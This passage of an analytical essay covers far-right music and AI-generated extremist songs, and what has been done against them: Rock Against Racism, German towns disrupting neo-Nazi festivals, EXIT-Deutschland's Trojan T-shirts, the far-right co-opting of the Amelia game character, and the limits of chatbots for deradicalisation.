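Copyright deals may affect how easily extremists can use commercial generators. Suno's settlement with Warner requires it to replace all its earlier models, which should stop users from going back to an old model whose checks they have learned to evade. Songs from the new models may be harder to detect at first, because detectors do worst on unfamiliar models. Deals could also give Suno more to lose from a scandal, since a large record company would not want its name linked to a song that praises Hitler. A licence that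 let users play their songs inside the service but not download them would be a much stronger control, although it would also drive some users to downloadable models.

Record companies are also putting pressure on distributors. Hypebot, the music business site that published Houghton's article, reported that Universal and Sony had sued DistroKid to reveal the scale of Suno and other AI music. DistroKid apparently dropped the Dutch asylum song, and if the lawsuit made it screen uploads more closely, that could affect far-right songs too. But the record companies want to protect their recordings, and a white power song with original words and a properly licensed tune doesn't infringe copyright.

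## Rival music, local opposition and help to leave

Musicians, townspeople and former extremists have opposed white power music, though they can't ban songs or delete them from Spotify. Some put on rival concerts for the same teenagers, some made far-right festivals hard to hold, and some helped members leave the scene.

### Rock Against Racism and the National Front

In August 1976 the guitarist Eric Clapton praised Enoch Powell on stage in Birmingham and told foreigners in the audience to leave the country. Red Saunders, a photographer and Clapton fan, wrote to the music press to point out how much Clapton owed to black music and to call for volunteers. *Walls Come Tumbling Down*, in the London Review of Books, reports that several hundred people answered. Rock Against Racism held its first concert in an east London pub that October, and two years later it had more than a hundred local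 groups.

The campaign put punk and reggae bands on the same bill, so white fans who came for punk spent the evening among black musicians and their fans. *Noisy, messy, unconventional and progressive* (Harris, 2019) retells organisers' memories of a July 1978 carnival in Manchester that drew 35,000 people. One said that teenagers went back to school and asked the local Nazi, "Where were you?" Another remembered seeing people from the fringes of the National Front dancing.

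Harris credits Rock Against Racism and its ally the Anti-Nazi League with pushing the Front back to the margins. Worley also thinks the campaign did much to discredit the Front, but calls the campaign's achievements temporary. The order of events makes it hard to give the music most of the credit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | The Front wins about 119,000 votes, or 5.3%, in the Greater London Council elections |
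| August 1977 | Thousands of opponents chase its marchers off the streets of Lewisham, in south London |
| January 1978 | Margaret Thatcher says on television that people fear being "swamped" by a different culture |
| April 1978 | Rock Against Racism holds its first carnival |
| May 1979 | The Front wins no seats in the general election, and Thatcher becomes prime minister |
| August 1979 | Rock Against Communism holds its first London concert |

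Trilling (2013), in *Thatcher*, argues that the Front had already peaked by 1978. It misread its London result, put its effort into street marches and suffered a humiliating defeat at Lewisham. It then stood a record number of candidates in 1979, which raised and then dashed its members' hopes. After Thatcher's interview, the Conservatives went from two points behind Labour to eleven ahead in one poll, although their immigration policy had not changed. Some of the Front's voters probably switched to the Conservatives as a more respectable choice.

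The first carnival came after most of this. Small concerts had been running since 1976, but they can hardly explain a national party's electoral collapse. They probably had more effect on teenagers, many of them too young to vote, who came to find the Front embarrassing to support.

The campaign didn't prevent white power music. By 1979 the Front's youth and music wings were among its few lively parts, according to the historian David Renton, and Rock Against Communism had copied its opponents' name. The two sides fought over the same bands. Jimmy Pursey, the singer of Sham 69, backed Rock Against Racism despite the band's far-right skinhead following, and in July 1979 the neo-Nazi British Movement attacked a Sham 69 concert in London and cut it short, as Worley and Copsey describe. But Rock Against Racism was much more popular, and its first carnival drew at least 500 times the audience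 of Rock Against Communism's first London concert.

Anti-racist skinheads competed with racist ones for the skinhead style. The 2 Tone bands of 1979, such as the Specials, had black and white members and played ska, which skinheads had liked from the start. Skinheads Against Racial Prejudice, founded in New York in 1987, told newcomers that the culture had Jamaican roots. A teenager who wanted the boots and the haircut could therefore find skinhead friends who weren't racists. How many teenagers joined them instead of racist skinheads is unknown.

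A later campaign, Love Music Hate Racism, tried to repeat the formula. Its London carnival drew more than 110,000 people in April 2008, days before an election in which it hoped to hurt the British National Party. Red Pepper's *Making music matter* reports that the party's London vote rose slightly and that it won its first seat on the London Assembly. The organisers said the party would have done even better without the carnival, but nobody can check that claim.

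The campaign had also sent half a million CDs to schools, with a teachers' union as sponsor. This was the same method as Panzerfaust's schoolyard plan, with the opposite message, and the evidence that it worked is no better. Billingham (2011), in *We want rebel music*, thinks such work did the British National Party real damage, but concedes that the party still won more than half a million votes in 2010. Billingham was also writing in a journal of the Socialist Workers Party, which had helped to launch Rock Against Racism.

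### Sophie Straat against the generated song

The Dutch reply to the AI song against asylum centres was a streaming campaign rather than a concert. Olivia Jaeggi, the Amsterdam student behind it, didn't want to send more plays to Taylor Swift, who was then at number one, so another student, Isa Boere, suggested "Vrijheid, gelijkheid, zusterschap" ("Freedom, Equality, Sisterhood") by Sophie Straat. In the song, Straat hopes for a world that no longer needs asylum centres (Burgerweeshuis, *Sophie Straat protest song*, 2025). According to Ad Valvas, some supporters played it on mute for hours before learning that muted plays didn't count. Critics called the campaign market manipulation. Straat gave the proceeds to a group that campaigns for a humane migration policy.

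The Dutch Council for Refugees made an AI song, "Ja, ja, ja, zo is Nederland" ("Yes, yes, yes, that's how the Netherlands is"), so both sides can evidently use AI to produce songs cheaply. But there is no sign that the Council's song reached a large audience, and it came out around the time the original disappeared from streaming services.

Neither song is likely to have changed many minds. Straat's supporters kept the asylum song from number one on Spotify in the Netherlands, but they streamed her song because they already agreed with it, and nobody surveyed the other side. Boere complained that the media had turned the matter into a contest between left and right. The OECD's list of press reports includes headlines about the race between the two songs, so coverage of Straat's song also publicised the asylum song.

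The clearer effects were on people who were already sympathetic. Applications to volunteer at the Council rose after the news coverage, though Ad Valvas gives no number. Boere, who had never been an activist, joined the feminist group Dolle Mina, which had spread the appeal. In Manchester in 1978, some of the Front's sympathisers were at least in the same field as the anti-racist bands. Streaming doesn't bring listeners together in that way, so fans of the asylum song could ignore Straat.

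Worley doubts that anyone could repeat Rock Against Racism now, because popular music matters less to young people and the media have splintered. The Dutch episode partly supports him. A national chart could still start a national argument, but the argument lasted about two weeks.

### Beer, access roads and a peace festival

German towns have found practical ways to spoil neo-Nazi festivals. After the huge festival in Themar in July 2017, the authorities in Thuringia stopped assuming they had to tolerate such events. *Hass und Kommerz* (2022), by MOBIT, which advises Thuringian communities on dealing with the far right, describes what happened to the next festival in the series.

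Organisers planned a neo-Nazi concert for August 2018 in the village of Mattstedt. The authorities refused them the site, a disused industrial plot, and won in court. In October the organisers moved the event to a meadow near Magdala, where a court barred them from using the only access road. They then held improvised concerts on the market square in Apolda. DW reports that hundreds of opponents had occupied the square before police removed them. On the second evening neo-Nazis attacked the police, who closed the event down. Magdala, a small town, later paid the organiser €25,000 to settle a lawsuit over the road.

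Alcohol bans may have worked better. Another festival in Themar drew 2,200 people in 2018 and 600 in 2019, when police enforced a ban. taz reports that a petrol station also closed. MOBIT thinks the ban spoiled the fun for some visitors, but the police had also become stricter about Hitler salutes, so the ban may not explain the whole fall.

In 2018 a neo-Nazi from Thuringia began holding concerts and combat sports in the grounds of a hotel in Ostritz, a small Saxon town on the Polish border. *Ostritzer Friedensfest* (ASSKomm, 2019), the town's own account, describes how the town reserved public spaces early and helped residents to run a peace festival at the same time, on the principle that they should stand for something as well as against something. More than 40 mayors signed a petition, and Saxony's premier became the peace festival's patron. The problems it lists include alcohol bans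 that sent festival-goers crowding into the supermarkets, and a failure to settle who was in overall charge for the weekend.

In June 2019 police confiscated 4,200 litres of beer at a neo-Nazi rock festival in Germany where a court had banned alcohol, according to DW's *Police take beer, interview musician* (2019). Locals then bought more than 200 crates of beer from a shop so that visitors couldn't replace it, according to JTA's *Germans protest neo-Nazi rock festival by buying up an entire town's beer supply*. About 600 people attended the festival. The same court stopped a counter-protest close to the festival for safety reasons.

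These measures mostly affected festivals, which made up only about a tenth of the 531 far-right music events that MOBIT counted in Thuringia from 2007 to 2021. In the year of the Mattstedt ban, the authorities prevented only six concerts, according to Schwertmüller, while MOBIT counted 72 that took place. Most of Thuringia's ordinary concerts were by then held in buildings that neo-Nazis owned or could use freely, where a town has far less say. In 2019, 49 of the 65 events were song evenings, which need little more than a back room.

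The Covid-19 pandemic stopped nearly all the gatherings, which no town had been able to do. Thuringia had only 14 events in 2021. Some musicians streamed their concerts, but few people watched, which MOBIT's contributors attribute to the lack of company and beer. Meanwhile, bands went into the studio, and the scene released slightly more records than in the years before. Fans still wanted the gatherings, though, and these returned when the restrictions ended.

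Closing an access road or confiscating beer can disrupt a concert, but not the spread of an AI song in a feed. Local opponents can act only where people gather to hear it, such as at a rally with a screen or in an active club's gym. If most people listen at home, a town council can do nothing about them.

One tactic used against neo-Nazi marches has moved online. In November 2014 opponents of an annual neo-Nazi march in Wunsiedel, Bavaria, had sponsors give €10 to an exit programme for every metre the marchers walked. The organisers later applied the idea to Facebook, donating €1 for each hateful post. Wichmann (2018), in *Successfully Countering Hate and Far-Right Propaganda*, reports donations of more than €70,000 by June 2018. At €1 a post, that would be about 70,000 posts, so the threat of a donation did little to stop people from posting. But the posts raised money for the posters' opponents,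 and the tactic would work equally well with songs.

### Musicians who left

George Burdi left the movement after his prison sentence for assault and later played in a multiracial band called Novacosm. Other singers have described similar turning points. Arno Michaelis, of the Milwaukee band Centurion, became a single father and saw friends killed or jailed. Christian Picciolini, who had sung in one of the first American white power bands, opened a record shop near Chicago and came to like his black, Jewish and gay customers. In these accounts, violence, children and ordinary kindness matter much more than argument, though former members who speak in public may not be typical.

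A singer's songs stay in circulation after he leaves. The neo-Nazi shop Midgard was still selling an album by Burdi's band more than twenty years after he quit.

Some musicians stop without changing their political views. The German rapper Chris Ares had a song at number one on Amazon's German chart in 2019, until protests led retailers to stop selling it. Platforms then removed his channels one by one, and in autumn 2020 he announced his retirement. MOBIT records no change in his politics, and other rappers on the scene's label kept reaching the charts. JW, who made the Dutch asylum song, also said he would stop making protest music because of threats he had received.

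Danny Bones is AI-generated, so he can't leave the scene after having children or going to prison, or write a memoir about how wrong he was. His makers could disown him, but few of his listeners followed them.

### The T-shirts in Gera

Bernd Wagner, a former police detective, and Ingo Hasselbach, a former neo-Nazi leader, founded EXIT-Deutschland, which helps people leave the German far right. In August 2011 the group posed as a supporter and offered 250 free T-shirts to the National Democratic Party, a neo-Nazi party that was running the festival "Rock für Deutschland" in Gera, in Thuringia. The party gave them to the first visitors. The shirts showed a skull and the words "Hardcore Rebels". When they were washed, this print came off and revealed EXIT's contact details and a message telling the owner that he could do what his T-shirt had done.

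EXIT-Deutschland's *Operation Trojaner T-Hemd* (2011) reports that organisers were sending warnings by text message within a day. The organisers claimed that the state had wasted thousands of euros of taxpayers' money, which EXIT denied. In sending the warnings, they also told everyone on their lists about EXIT. About 600 people had attended, so the warnings probably reached many who had no shirt.

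The advertising agency that worked on the project entered it for an industry prize. The entry, Cannes Lions (2015), gives these results for a budget of €4,000:

- Visits to EXIT's website rose from 643 in the week before to 107,351 in the week of the festival.
- Donations in one month were almost five times the usual amount.
- The rate at which neo-Nazis came forward to leave trebled.

The number of visits to the site mostly measures publicity. The entry gives a figure of 25,000 far-right followers in Germany, and even if each had visited once, they would account for less than a quarter of the visits. The donations presumably came from EXIT's supporters.

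Only the trebling of requests for help bears on whether anyone left, and both the agency and EXIT had reason to present it favourably. Wichmann, who works for EXIT, also says that requests tripled, but neither source gives the number or the period. A rise from two to six would be a much smaller success than one from twenty to sixty. Asking for help is also not the same as leaving, and one person whose testimony EXIT-Deutschland (2014) published had stopped being active before making contact.

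The project was still well designed. It cost €16 a shirt and reached people whom EXIT could not have approached openly. Owners discovered the message at home, away from their comrades, and could keep the number until they needed it. Wichmann doesn't claim an immediate effect but hopes people will remember EXIT when they begin to have doubts.

The harder work came after the phone call. A woman called Franka wrote that she had lost her whole social environment and that EXIT filled the loneliness. EXIT had to replace the company that the scene had given its recruits, and this takes people's time, as recruiting did. Someone who has only listened to generated songs at home may find it easier to give up, but EXIT can't reach him by handing out shirts at a festival.

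### How Amelia changed sides

The far right has also taken over a message meant to weaken it. In 2023 Shout Out UK, a non-profit that teaches media literacy, launched the computer game *Pathways* with Home Office funding. Players guide a student called Charlie through situations that could lead to extremism. One minor character, Amelia, is a purple-haired schoolgirl with anti-immigration views.

In January 2026 far-right users made the game character Amelia a heroine. They posted AI videos in which she hit the prime minister, Keir Starmer, hugged Paddington Bear and shouted racist insults, according to The Star's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far-right* (2026). Tommy Robinson shared some of the videos, KION reports. Members of the Women's Safety Initiative went to Parliament Square dressed as Amelia and chanted "We are all Amelia", according to Ynetnews' *UK government's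 'own goal'*. A crowd can evidently act out an invented character, though these protesters already belonged to a group.

In *The Monetisation of Outrage*, Bergamini, the founder of Shout Out UK, gives the makers' view. Bergamini says that misleading press coverage set off the takeover, that most of the networks involved were outside Britain, and that Amelia was being used in extremist imagery within hours. Anonymous developers launched a cryptocurrency named after her, which Bergamini calls a scam on "often lonely, predominantly white boys". Staff received threats. Bergamini wants platforms to stop paying for AI-generated political manipulation and hate, and wants large technology companies to pay a 1% levy on their British profits to fund media literacy.

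In that account, the press, the platforms and profiteers are to blame, but the game's design probably contributed too. A game about recruitment needs a recruiter whom teenagers might like, and a likeable character with extremist opinions is useful to extremists. Siddharth Venkataramakrishnan, an analyst at ISD, called the resulting meme "catchy" and "very sexualised".

AI made the takeover quick. The National Front took three years to copy Rock Against Racism and had to find bands willing to play, whereas the people who took over Amelia needed only her picture and a prompt. Anyone who designs a counter-message now has to ask how opponents could use it, and a cartoon character is especially easy to reuse. This doesn't show that the game failed with the pupils who played it, since Bergamini reports no measurements of its effect on them.

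### Arguments written by AI

Extremists can hijack a character more easily than a conversation. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. Nobody has shown a comparable effect for songs opposing extremism, and there is no reason to expect anti-racist songs to change minds more than racist ones do.

The chatbot experiments' participants had agreed to take part, unlike the people EXIT targeted. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that secretly inserting anti-racist points into everyday chatbot conversations is unpromising, and it would give extremists a true story about manipulation to tell. It would be more honest to print a chatbot's contact details on something like EXIT's shirt, so that someone with doubts could question it at any hour before talking to a person.

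Belief is only part of what keeps people in extremist scenes. EXIT's staff tried to replace the friends Franka had lost, which a chatbot can't do. A chatbot might help more with someone who has radicalised alone and has no comrades to answer to. None of these experiments set out to recruit such people, who are unlikely to volunteer.
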